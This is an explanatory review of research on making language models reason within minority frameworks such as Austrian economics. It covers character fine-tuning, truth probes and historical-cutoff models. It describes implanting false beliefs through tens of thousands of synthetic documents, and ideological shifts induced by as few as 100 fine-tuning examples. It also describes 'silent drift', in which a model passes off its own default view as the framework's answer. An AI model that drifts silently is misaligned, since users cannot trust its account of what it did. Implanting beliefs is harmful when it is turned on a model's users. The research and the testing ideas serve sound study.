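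The researchers tested how firmly a model held an outdated belief by writing it into the conversation as the model's own earlier statement and then replying, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The fine-tuned models defended the belief 14.2% of the time, and models given only a prompt or examples did so even less often. In an example published by Sturgeon and colleagues, the fine-tuned Darwin model largely withdrew the claim about the aether, responding that the question was "quite beyond my competence".

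That reply is good role-play, since Darwin wasn't a physicist and the instructions for writing the training answers described a modest man who acknowledged uncertainty. But the same fine-tuned characters defended 64.9% of the claims that people accepted then and still accept. A Victorian naturalist couldn't have known which of the era's beliefs would survive, so the difference probably comes from the model's modern knowledge.

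These figures give a rough adherence score of (14.2 − 0.5) ÷ (64.9 − 0.5), or 0.21. The score assumes that a faithful character would defend outdated beliefs as often as true ones (64.9%), and that the default is the rate for false claims the character would also reject (0.5%).

A second test used a follow-up question whose answer depended on the outdated belief. The fine-tuned models' answers were consistent with the belief 34.5% of the time. An Austrian equivalent of an inconsistent answer would be attributing the slump to cheap credit and then, when asked about cutting interest rates, recommending it. The challenge about experts is also realistic, since members of minority schools often hear it.

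### Reading truth from a model's activations

Sturgeon and colleagues also used a *truth probe*, a simple classifier that reads from a model's activations whether it represents a statement as true. They recorded the activations for 800 true and 800 false statements about ordinary facts, and fitted a weighted sum of those numbers that separates the two groups. They then rescaled the result:

calibrated score = (statement's score − average for false statements) ÷ (average for true statements − average for false statements)

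On the probe's scale, a typical falsehood scores 0 and a typical truth scores 1. Fine-tuning on the 300 answers raised the score of outdated beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama and 0.04 in the smaller Qwen 3 8B. After training, these beliefs scored 0.43 in Llama, while claims that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that prompts, examples and ordinary fine-tuning change a model's output but barely change what it represents as true.

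However, Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement sounds rather than whether the model believes it. The outdated beliefs scored about 0.38 even before fine-tuning, well above a typical falsehood, which suggests that plausibility affects the score.

A probe's results also depend on which of the network's successive processing layers it reads. A probe fitted to plain text worked well on text in chat format at layer 56 of Llama, but did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Some of the researchers' results come from layer 30, including the finding that the fine-tuned models defended about 7% of beliefs scoring one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above it. That finding would otherwise be good evidence that the probes measure something relevant.

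A model with a low probe score may still be able to reason from a premise, just as people regularly work out what follows from assumptions they reject. The scores are better evidence of whether training replaced the model's default view than of whether the model can set that view aside.

### Open Character Training

Open Character Training has three steps. The researchers first write a short description of a character's voice and worldview and have one model answer questions as that character. They then train a second model to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones. Finally, they fine-tune the second model on descriptions of itself that it wrote in character.

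The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning and with *emergent misalignment*, the kind of broad damage caused by training on insecure code. The misaligned models in the table had learned to give bad medical advice, and the researchers tested them on false claims about other subjects.

| Training | Claims defended, Llama (%) | Later reasoning consistent with claim, Llama (%) | Claims defended, Qwen (%) |
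|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 14.2 | 34.5 | 17.3 |
| Open Character Training | 62.3 | 70.1 | 41.6 |
| Emergent misalignment | 56 | 82 | 43 |

Open Character Training made both models much more committed to the character's beliefs. It also made Llama deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

The probe results support the same conclusion but are less certain. Sturgeon and colleagues report that this method moved the outdated beliefs further toward "true" than falsehoods the character would also reject, by 0.20 in Llama and 0.09 in Qwen, compared with −0.03 and 0.05 for ordinary fine-tuning. The Llama figure depends on the probe, falling to 0.04 with one fitted before the training but rising to 0.39 if that probe is only recalibrated afterwards. Emergent misalignment moved the truth representation most, raising the scores of claims that denied or excused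 historical atrocities by 0.28 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen. But those models also kept defending false claims about harmless subjects, so their defence rates partly reflect a general tendency not to back down.

The amount of training doesn't seem to explain why Open Character Training had a deeper effect. Models fine-tuned on 4,000 to 7,000 answers in the character of Ada Lovelace defended her outdated beliefs at most 10% of the time. The second step may explain the difference, because ordinary examples show a model what Darwin would say without marking its usual answer as wrong.

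### Teaching the premises as facts

Another approach leaves out the character and trains the model to treat the framework's premises as facts. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 24 false claims, ranging from plausible news stories to a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. For each claim, a language model wrote varied news articles, textbooks and other documents from a world where the claim is true. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents. For comparison, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts for each claim and used the most effective one.

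Both methods led the model to use the claims in new tasks. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model used it, the researchers asked for smart oven software and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

The methods differed more when the models were challenged. Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the fine-tuned ones mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model.

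The researchers also had a fine-tuned Qwen3-32B think critically for up to about 1,200 tokens, which did almost nothing to weaken the implanted claims. Kaplan, by contrast, found that training on harmful medical advice affected a small model's answers much less when thinking was on. The results may differ because documents describing a whole world give the model supporting facts to reason from, while examples of bad advice don't.

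Claims that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. The model that had learned the wrong law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive prompt could also make an ordinary truth probe classify most false claims as true. Their prompt presented a claim as true, while Sturgeon's told the model to play someone who would have believed it. This difference may explain why the finding seems to contradict the results on historical characters. A user who wants Austrian analysis might therefore do better to state the theory's premises as facts than to ask the model to play an Austrian economist, though the model may still abandon those premises when challenged.

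The researchers then fitted a stricter probe to distinguish the implanted claims from real knowledge in a smaller model. It identified most of the implanted claims but missed the most plausible ones, including every claim about events after the model's training data ended.

A school of thought is harder to train into a model than a single fact, such as a baking temperature. Slocum and colleagues caution that they tested isolated facts, not connected systems of belief or values. The Austrian theory is plausible enough that a model shouldn't treat it as absurd, but the pretraining text contains many arguments against it and few against baking cakes at 450°F.

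### Why later training can undo fine-tuning

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that fine-tuned behaviour is easy to lose because a model learns it from so little text. They treat a language model as a program for compressing data.

The better a model predicts text, the fewer bits it takes to store that text. If a model gives the next word a probability of *p*, an efficient code needs −log₂ *p* bits to record it, which is one bit for a probability of 1/2 and three bits for 1/8. Training a model to predict text is therefore equivalent to training it to compress text. A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly, and it saves the most space overall by compressing the largest body of text well. Ji and colleagues compare this to a region that invests in its big city before its villages.

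Now suppose a developer trains the model on a small amount of new data. Compression of all the earlier text gets worse, but not equally. Up to a constant factor, the result is:

rate of loss on fine-tuning text = *k* × rate of loss on pretraining text

Here *k* is the size of the pretraining text divided by the size of the fine-tuning text. If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining text as fine-tuning text, the fine-tuned behaviour deteriorates roughly 10,000 times as fast. Two springs joined end to end behave similarly, since the same pull stretches the weaker one further.

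The proof relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model learns all the datasets together, although developers train on them in sequence. It also assumes that the datasets have nothing in common, but the pretraining data of a model fine-tuned on Austrian economics will already have included some.

The experimental evidence is suggestive. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in stages and collected answers from each stage. Training a model back toward an earlier stage gave a lower error than training it forward in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In a second experiment, they trained small models on up to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on up to 2,000 of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more of the first kind scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. Scores initially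 fell faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining, though the largest model in that comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

Ordinary use doesn't cause any of this, because it doesn't change a model's weights. The risk arises when a developer trains a model on Austrian economics and later trains it on something else. The second experiment used training that directly opposed the first, so it doesn't show how much damage unrelated training would do. A model that rebounds moves toward its pretraining text, which doesn't exactly match its default view because post-training shaped that view too.

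### Training that spreads to other subjects

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) found that the effects of fine-tuning spread well beyond the topics in the training examples. This matters for teaching a school of thought, which a model must be able to apply to new topics. The researchers used GPT-4 to write left-wing and right-wing answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 answers about one topic, after removing any questions that also touched on another. They then scored the models' answers on all six topics from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

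Training a model on partisan answers about one topic usually shifted its answers on other topics in the same direction. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-wing about science after training on right-wing answers about race. As few as 100 examples were enough to cause this shift, and it persisted when partisan answers made up only 2% of the training data. GPT-4 also scored the answers, so some of the measured shift might reflect partisan phrasing instead of partisan views, though human annotators largely agreed with its ratings.

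Fine-tuning can also teach finer distinctions than left and right. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three small models on politicians' statements, party manifestos and bills in Congress to represent five positions on the American political spectrum. Fine-tuning improved the match to each position considerably, and also naming the position in the prompt improved it only a little more.

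This spread is useful when the framework's views belong together. An Austrian economist who distrusts central banks will probably also object to price controls, so it helps if a model can learn one view from the other. But some Austrian economists hold views on immigration or guns that their economics doesn't predict. A model that fills in those views from a political stereotype caricatures the framework.

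Training can even instil a belief that the examples rarely state. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, fine-tuned ten models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions came from one of six beliefs about oneself, such as being incapable or being lovable, but words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The models then answered questions about new situations, such as how they would cope or whom they would blame, by choosing from six responses. Before training, they chose the response matching a given belief 16.7% of the time, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the one matching their trained belief between 31% and 41% of the time.

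The effect of training went beyond a gloomy or cheerful tone, and it persisted when the researchers gave the model a different role. Describing the belief in a prompt worked less well, because the prompt's effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for how closely each response resembled the wording they had supplied, while the effect of training remained.

These results look more favourable to ordinary fine-tuning than those for Darwin, but the tests were easier. Wu and colleagues didn't challenge the models' choices, and a language model has no established facts to draw on about whether it is lovable. Still, the experiment suggests a way to train a model in Austrian economics. A developer could write an Austrian economist's reactions to hundreds of news stories, such as a cut in interest rates or a bank rescue, train the model on them, and test whether it applies the theory to subjects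 the stories didn't cover.

### Imitating a single judge

A model can also be fine-tuned to follow one person. Zheng and colleagues cite *JudgeMeNot* (2026), a project that personalises language models to emulate judicial reasoning in Hebrew. Judges seem well suited to this, because their job produces a large body of signed, reasoned writing.

But Posner and Saran decided against fine-tuning in their war crimes experiment, partly because published opinions omit some of what influences judges. Sympathy for the defendant influenced the human judges who decided the same appeal, but none of them mentioned it in their written explanations. A model trained on such opinions would learn how judges justify their decisions, but not everything that influences those decisions. Posner and Saran make the same point about ideology.

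Training on votes, as with the fine-tuned Supreme Court model, avoids this problem because a vote reflects all of a judge's motives, stated or not. But a lawyer who wants to know which argument would persuade a judge needs more than a predicted vote, and a scholar applying the judge's stated philosophy to a new question may not want the unstated motives included.

### Models without a modern default

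All of these methods start with a modern model and try to override what it has learned. Some researchers instead train a model from scratch on text from before a chosen date. The Ranke-4B models, built by a team of economic historians, were trained on 80 billion tokens of historical text, with cut-off dates between 1913 and 1946. The 1913 version can't draw on Keynes's *General Theory*, which was published in 1936.

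Modern models are bad at keeping later knowledge out of writing set in the past. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) found that prompting alone didn't make leading models write convincingly as people of a past period. Fine-tuning a commercial model on about 200 passages from the period, for $29.50, produced the right style, but human readers could still tell its writing from authentic passages. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, likewise found that models trained from scratch kept historical periods apart better than fine-tuned modern ones. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, doesn't count a fine-tuned modern model as having a cut-off date.

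Keeping later knowledge out of a historical model is difficult. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses and other modern additions from the scanned books. Some later text still got in, because catalogues often date a journal by its first volume, and the trained model contained information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Training a historical model to converse can also introduce modern ideas, since developers usually use a modern model to write the example answers. Luo and colleagues accepted only answers whose words, apart from common function words, came from a historical source passage.

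The TypewriterLM version with the most historical knowledge gave correct information about only 0.6% of the post-1913 events it was tested on. It did so for only 20.3% of earlier events, so it seems to lack historical knowledge in general as well as knowledge of later events. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on 260 billion tokens, gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cut-off, but it could also name the US president of 1936, which is after the cut-off.

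Historical models reason poorly by modern standards. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense with four options per question, TypewriterLM scored 36.1%, while Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, scored 65.9%. Part of the gap comes from the test's modern language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote suitable questions in the style and setting of an earlier century, TypewriterLM's score rose to 40.0% and Qwen's fell to 54.0%.

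*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off when it tested how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they couldn't compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers. No model of either kind was fully convincing.

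According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's developers estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as good as GPT-3.5.

Even a perfect historical model would default to the majority opinion of the books that survived. In TypewriterLM's case, 97.7% of the text comes from a single collection, the Harvard Library's. An economist's minority view from 1913 would still be a minority view in that model. Selecting training texts by date also can't isolate a current school of thought, because Austrians and Keynesians publish in the same years. A developer would have to train on Austrian texts alone, and there are surely far too few of them to teach a model to reason.

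### What training costs

Training data ranges from 300 short answers for a fine-tuned Darwin to tens of billions of tokens for a historical model. Slocum and colleagues needed 40,000 documents to implant a single claim. They also had to mix in 40,000 ordinary web pages and mark the synthetic documents with a special tag to keep the model from bringing up the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

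Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the framework, as it did with the general knowledge of the Republican debate agents. Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the reactions of somebody who feels incapable answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right, about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief. Training a model on the cautious prose of a particular school might similarly make it less willing to answer questions about anything else.

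Each framework also needs its own training. Paschalides and colleagues made a separate version of each model for each of their five political positions. A user can compare an Austrian, a Marxist and a Keynesian reading of the same recession with three prompts, but fine-tuning would require three models. A fine-tuned model may also keep applying an old version of the framework, as happened with revised codebooks.

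## When a model should depart from the framework

The adherence score counts every move back toward the default view as a shortfall, but sometimes the user is better off if the model leaves the framework. For example, if someone asks a model to reason within a school of medicine that treats fevers with mercury, a model that adheres fully could recommend a treatment that poisons the patient.

A model can respond in several ways when its default view conflicts with the framework it was asked to use. Suppose a user asks for an Austrian economist's advice on a recession and the model's default view favours stimulus. The model can answer within the framework and recommend no stimulus. It can also add that many economists would disagree, without changing the Austrian answer. Or it can recommend public spending. If it tells the user that it is setting the theory aside, this is a stated departure.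 If it presents the advice as Austrian, this is silent drift.

### Reasons to stay

People are often entitled to standards that others find odd. A teacher can decide what makes a good essay, and an investor can refuse to lend at interest for religious reasons, without having to convince a model first. OpenAI makes a related point in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains its public rules for model behaviour. If the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

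This argument is weaker when the framework affects people who didn't choose it. The teacher's choice affects the pupils' grades, and a finance minister's choice of economist affects the whole country.

Minority theories also need competent advocates. Nobody can test a theory until someone works out what it predicts, including the predictions that look wrong. If a model endorses a little stimulus in an Austrian analysis without saying that this departs from the theory, it removes the claim that most clearly separates the theory from its rivals, and critics have nothing to refute. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith add that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Askell and Carlsmith want to avoid "a homogenization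 of views".

An opponent could object that many minority theories are unpopular because they failed, and that a fluent essay for a bad theory can circulate long after readers have lost track of the prompt behind it. That harm is real, but a clear label on the essay would reduce it. A half-hearted argument with the same label would only misinform people about the theory.

Silent correction misleads whoever relies on the output. Suppose a civil servant asks a model to analyse a recession as five schools of economics would, and faithful answers would put two schools in favour of stimulus and three against. If the model drifts to the consensus view on two of the three, the civil servant sees four schools in favour and mistakes this for broad agreement between independent traditions. Even if stimulus is the right policy, the model could have argued for it openly, and the civil servant could then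 have weighed that argument as one opinion instead of two extra schools.

### Reasons to leave

The most obvious reason to leave a framework is that acting on its false premises could hurt someone. But the model's default view may be wrong too. Most of the models Lee and colleagues tested were less accurate on economic findings that supported the free-market side, so a model that overrides a market-oriented framework will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. Its default views on poisons are presumably more reliable, so the case for departing is stronger in medicine than in economics.

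A framework may also be badly specified. OpenAI warns in its current Model Spec that a model that follows instructions only literally fails people in the cases they didn't fully anticipate (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). But an apparent mistake may be deliberate. In Jang and colleagues' altered rabbit puzzle, a reasoning model decided that "permanently infertile" couldn't be meant literally. Experts with unusual standards will look mistaken more often than other people, so a model that corrects apparent mistakes will fail them most often.

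Full compliance can also become flattery, since someone who already believes a theory can have a model reason within it indefinitely without hearing an objection. But a framework's conclusions aren't always welcome. If the owner of a building company that expanded during the boom asks for an Austrian analysis, a faithful answer is that the company may be one of the malinvestments and that nobody should rescue it. A flattering answer would make an exception for the company. The risk comes more from the user's choice of framework, which a model can address by saying once that the theory has serious critics.

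### Frameworks with more than one reading

A model can stay within a framework and still settle a question that its user should have settled. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) use the term *ambiguity collapse* for cases where a term has several legitimate meanings and a model picks one, bypassing the discussion through which people normally work out what such terms mean. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even someone who means only emotional harm will meet borderline cases. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and it used ChatGPT to screen its whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book by hand.

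People also decide what ambiguous terms mean all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think models are different because so many people consult the same systems, because readers tend to treat a polished answer as final, and because there is usually no procedure for appealing a model's interpretation, as there is for a court's. Their point about readers is tentative, and it probably applies less to a scholar who asked for one school's view than to a parent who asked whether a film is "appropriate".

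One risk they list is *normative smuggling*, in which a model replaces the user's reasons with its own criteria and presents the result as neutral. A judge does this when it names a winner even though the rubric leaves the matter open. They also mention "Fatwa Engines" and "Digital Rabbis", programs that reduce varied religious traditions to a single meaning.

The same could happen with a school of economics. If Austrian economists disagree about whether a central bank should ever rescue a failing bank, a model might always choose the Austrian position closest to its default view and not mention the others. Some Austrians would accept each of its answers, so the model might score well on adherence even though its default view had shaped those answers.

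Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer a conceptual argument with examples, but they don't measure how often collapse happens or how much harm it does. They also accept that models often have to choose one reading to be useful. A model that listed every reading of every term would be hedging. A reasonable compromise is for the model to choose a reading and say so when another would change the conclusion.

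### What developers ask of their models

Askell and Carlsmith apply Claude's honesty rules to *sincere assertions*, in which Claude states in its own voice that something is true. The rules don't cover *performative assertions*, which both speakers know are not "a direct expression of one’s first-person views". Claude can therefore write a persuasive essay or play a role on request without lying. Mowshowitz, in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, treats honesty as a hard constraint with rare exceptions, including explicit role-play and devil's advocacy.

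Askell and Carlsmith also write that Claude isn't being deceptive if it "answers questions accurately within a framework whose presumption is clear from context". Silent drift fails the accuracy requirement, because a Keynesian recommendation isn't an accurate answer within Austrian economics. That doesn't make all drift deceptive, since they define deception as an attempt to create false beliefs, and a model may drift without trying to create any.

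The second condition can fail even when the model follows the framework perfectly. If a company that sells herbal remedies assigns the framework in a system prompt, its customers may see a confident answer without knowing that the model is answering within a particular tradition. Askell and Carlsmith let companies give Claude a custom persona, but not use it to deceive users with false information or endanger their health.

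When Claude is unwilling to do all of a task, Anthropic wants it to act as a "transparent conscientious objector". Claude should make clear that it isn't fully helping, but it need not say why. Anthropic counts a watered-down answer with no explanation as a fault. When Claude says it is departing from a framework, it doesn't always have to give its own opinion either, because Anthropic wants it by default not to volunteer opinions on contested political topics such as abortion.

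OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment where their instructions run out, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight".

According to *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of that announcement, models should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but a model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. A model may give an Austrian analysis when a user requests one, but not just because the user seems to admire Hayek. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model is doing, which is hard to reconcile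 with presenting a default view as an Austrian one.

The passage that Mowshowitz quotes rejects silent correction because a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment. The model can point out overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act on a guess about what the user would choose after more thought.

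KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the new rules, explains that preferences a model infers from context, such as earlier conversations, must never override explicit instructions of the same or higher rank. When something is unclear or sensitive, or a mistake would have serious consequences, the model should disclose its assumption or ask. For example, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a supplier's bank details have changed.

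Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, but both documents discourage a model from quietly replacing what the user asked for. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as described. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

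### Tarot, essays and medicine

Askell and Carlsmith illustrate answering within a framework with a question about what a tarot card means. The Tower, for instance, traditionally stands for sudden upheaval. Claude can explain this without discussing whether tarot predicts anything, and the user can ask about that separately. A model that drifted toward the consensus view might describe the Tower as mild encouragement to plan ahead, which would misstate the card's traditional meaning without making the user any more sceptical of tarot.

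A user who draws the Tower and asks whether to sell their house may want to know more than what tarot readers would say. A good reply would explain the card and then add that it is no basis for selling a house.

Drift matters more when a model is grading with an eccentric rubric, because grades affect other people. Suppose a teacher starts every essay at 10 marks and deducts two for each metaphor. One pupil hands in a vivid essay with four metaphors, and another hands in a dull one with none. The rubric gives them 2 and 10, but the model would give them 9 and 5 by default. If it drifts most of the way back to its default marks and gives them 7 and 6, the pupil who ignored the teacher's rule gets the higher mark, and the teacher has no way of knowing why.

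The best reason to depart from the rubric is that a silly rule could deny a gifted writer a good grade. But if the teacher announced the rule in advance, a grader that only partly applies it is unfair to the pupils who followed it. Askell and Carlsmith discuss a similar case, in which a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with. Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug the user's way. Here, the model could grade by the rubric and tell the teacher that the vivid essay lost eight marks for metaphors alone. If the rubric doesn't make clear whether a metaphor inside a quotation counts, the model should ask once before it starts grading. But the model should openly refuse to apply a rubric that deducted marks for a pupil's religion.

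An accurate answer about a medical tradition that lacks evidence can injure someone. If a user asks how much mercury a tradition prescribes for a fever, stating the dose isn't a lie as long as the user knows it is only the tradition's dose. Askell and Carlsmith therefore want Claude to be careful with questions about alternative medicine, but they base this more on its principles for avoiding harm than on its principles of honesty.

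Claude is meant to weigh, among other things, how likely and severe the harm is, whether users are risking only their own health, and how vulnerable the people involved are. If a historian asks how much mercury physicians prescribed in 1650, the model can give the figure. If a parent asks how much mercury to give a feverish child, the model should say that it is departing from the framework, explain that mercury is poisonous, decline to give a dose and tell the parent to call a doctor. If the remedy is homeopathic and so dilute that almost none of the original substance remains, the dose is harmless, and the danger is that the child goes without effective treatment. The model could give the usual dose but make clear that the remedy won't treat the illness.

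### What can be said for silent drift

The mercury example offers the best defence of silent drift, because a model that presents a harmlessly small dose as the traditional one might protect a child whose parent would ignore a warning. But the parent would then believe that the tradition recommends safe doses, and might trust its next remedy or find the real dose in a book. An open refusal protects the child of any parent willing to listen, and it doesn't make the tradition look safer than it is.

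The other reasons for departing from the framework don't justify doing so silently either. If a framework rests on a false premise, a quiet correction gives the user a more sensible conclusion but leaves them believing the premise. If a rubric is faulty and the model quietly corrects for it, the teacher never learns that it needs fixing. Quiet correction can even be a kind of flattery, because an admirer of Austrian economics who never sees its harshest conclusions has less reason to doubt it. People who think the model should have stayed within the framework object simply that they didn't get the analysis they asked for.

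Few people would use a model that flagged every choice of emphasis, and Askell and Carlsmith list excessive caveats among the faults they want Claude to avoid. A model probably needs to announce a departure from the framework only when the departure changes a conclusion that the user might rely on.

A model also can't disclose drift that it hasn't detected. Sometimes it evidently has detected a conflict, as in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, where some models' reasoning mentioned conflicts that their explanations omitted. Developers could train models to include these conflicts in their answers. If the reasoning shows no sign of a conflict, a disclosure rule won't help, and the user has to catch the drift some other way.

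## How to test whether a model stays within a framework

A test for undisclosed drift has to measure whether the model stays within the framework. It also has to rule out that the model doesn't know the framework, is repeating memorized text, or is caricaturing the framework. Nobody appears to have published a test that does all of this, but researchers have tried most of the parts separately, and these can be combined into eight steps. The steps work for a school of thought, such as Austrian economics, and for one expert's rubric, such as the teacher's, which deducts marks for metaphors.

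### Step 1: Write questions that separate the framework from the default

Members of the school should write the questions, because outsiders may know only its most famous positions. Most should be *conflict items*, where the school's answer differs from the model's usual one. For example, suppose interest rates stayed near zero for years, and builders who borrowed heavily are now going bankrupt. Should the government guarantee their loans? An Austrian economist would say no, because guarantees prolong malinvestments, but a model might by default recommend guarantees for the stronger firms.

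The test also needs *agreement items*, questions on which the school and the default give the same answer, such as whether rent control causes shortages. A model that reversed all its usual opinions could do well on the conflict items but would fail these.

For the teacher, a conflict item is a pair of essays in which the model prefers the one with more metaphors. In an agreement item, the model prefers the one with fewer.

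The cases should be new or invented, since models had probably memorized many of the verdicts in LePhilBench. The wording also shouldn't give the answer away. For example, a question that mentions malinvestment suggests an Austrian answer even when no framework is assigned. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* by rewriting each test question around a related but different concept.

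Several Austrian economists should then answer every item without seeing the author's answer. If they disagree, researchers can accept either answer as adherence or drop the item. The teacher can mark the same essays twice, a few weeks apart, to show how consistent the standard is.

Testers should fix the questions and scoring rules before collecting any answers. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) did this with a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal even a one-character change.

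### Step 2: Record the default

The tester next asks every question with no framework assigned, but even a plain question isn't neutral. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When it began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the figure fell to between 14% and 43%. When asked to describe who was asking the plain questions, the models usually named a researcher, pollster or academic.

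The prompts with and without the framework should therefore describe the user in the same way, or the adherence score will include some sycophancy. Recording a second default with the instruction "answer as an economist" also helps, because it separates the effect of the role from the effect of the school. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) made a similar check in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*. They had 43 models vote as American legislators, judges and voters, then repeated the analysis without the roles, and their main conclusions held.

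The order of the answer options matters too. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model chose the left-wing option 61% of the time when it came second and 78% when it came first. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results removes this effect.

The tester should record the model's default answers twice, once to choose the conflict items and again to provide a baseline. Suppose a model gives the Austrian answer to a question half of the time without any instruction. If it gives the other answer in the first run, the question will count as a conflict item, and the model will appear to move toward the Austrian view in half of later runs, even without instruction.

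### Step 3: Check that the model knows the framework

A separate session should test whether the model knows the framework. The model should explain the theory, pick out the Austrian paragraph from several on the same subject, and state how an Austrian economist would answer each conflict item. If it doesn't know the school's answer to an item, a wrong answer there isn't evidence of drift. For the teacher's rubric, the model can count the metaphors in a few passages, because a model that misses half of them will give the wrong marks even if it applies the rule faithfully.

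These checks are cheap, so they should come before the expensive human scoring. Halterman and Keith recommend the same order for codebooks.

### Step 4: Score conclusions apart from vocabulary

The tester now assigns the framework and asks each question in a new session. One group of scorers sees only the final recommendation. Another group sees the reasoning and decides whether the recommendation follows from the school's premises. This second group can catch answers whose recommendation fits the school but whose reasoning does not, such as "no stimulus, because public debt is already too high".

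A model's use of a framework's vocabulary deserves little weight. Xu and colleagues scored small models on expressing a general idea, expressing it in a particular way, and using a specific word. With ordinary prompting, the models did about equally well at all three, so using an Austrian term is no harder than expressing an Austrian idea.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model can import an outside idea without using its usual name. Zhang banned modern terms such as "density" and had models work out the rules of Aristotelian physics from descriptions of everyday events. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 instead wrote "heavier per equal volume", which is the definition of density.

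*Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a scoring scale for questions about imaginary physical laws. An answer scores 3 if it applies the new law throughout, 2 if it tries to but makes a serious error, 1 if it mostly falls back on real physics, and 0 if it refuses or is irrelevant. The distinction between 2 and 1 is useful because it separates mistakes from drift. A test of whether a model stays within a framework would also need categories for answers that hedge, caricature the framework, or say they are departing from it.

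### Step 5: Change one premise

A model might know that Austrians oppose bailouts without being able to derive that position from Austrian theory. The tester can check by changing a premise and seeing whether the conclusion changes with it. For example, the prompt could describe an economy where banks can lend only what people have saved. Credit can't exceed savings there, so the usual Austrian explanation of a slump no longer applies, and a model that still blames cheap credit is reciting that explanation instead of reasoning from the theory. The tester should also change details that don't matter to the theory, such as the name of the country, and check that the conclusion stays the same.

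With the teacher's rubric, a tester could tell the model to add two marks for each metaphor instead of deducting them. This is the same idea as swapping category names or reversing a grading criterion.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes an arithmetic test in which addition and subtraction come before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 is 20 instead of 14. On problems with altered rules of this kind, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2%. In the published example, the model used the normal rule. Confusion could also lower accuracy, so the tester should count how many wrong answers are the ones the normal rule would give.

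### Step 6: Repeat the test with an invented framework

Austrian economics appears in the training data along with many arguments against it. A model could therefore score high by remembering what Austrians say, or low because their critics influenced it. An invented school has neither supporters nor critics in the training data.

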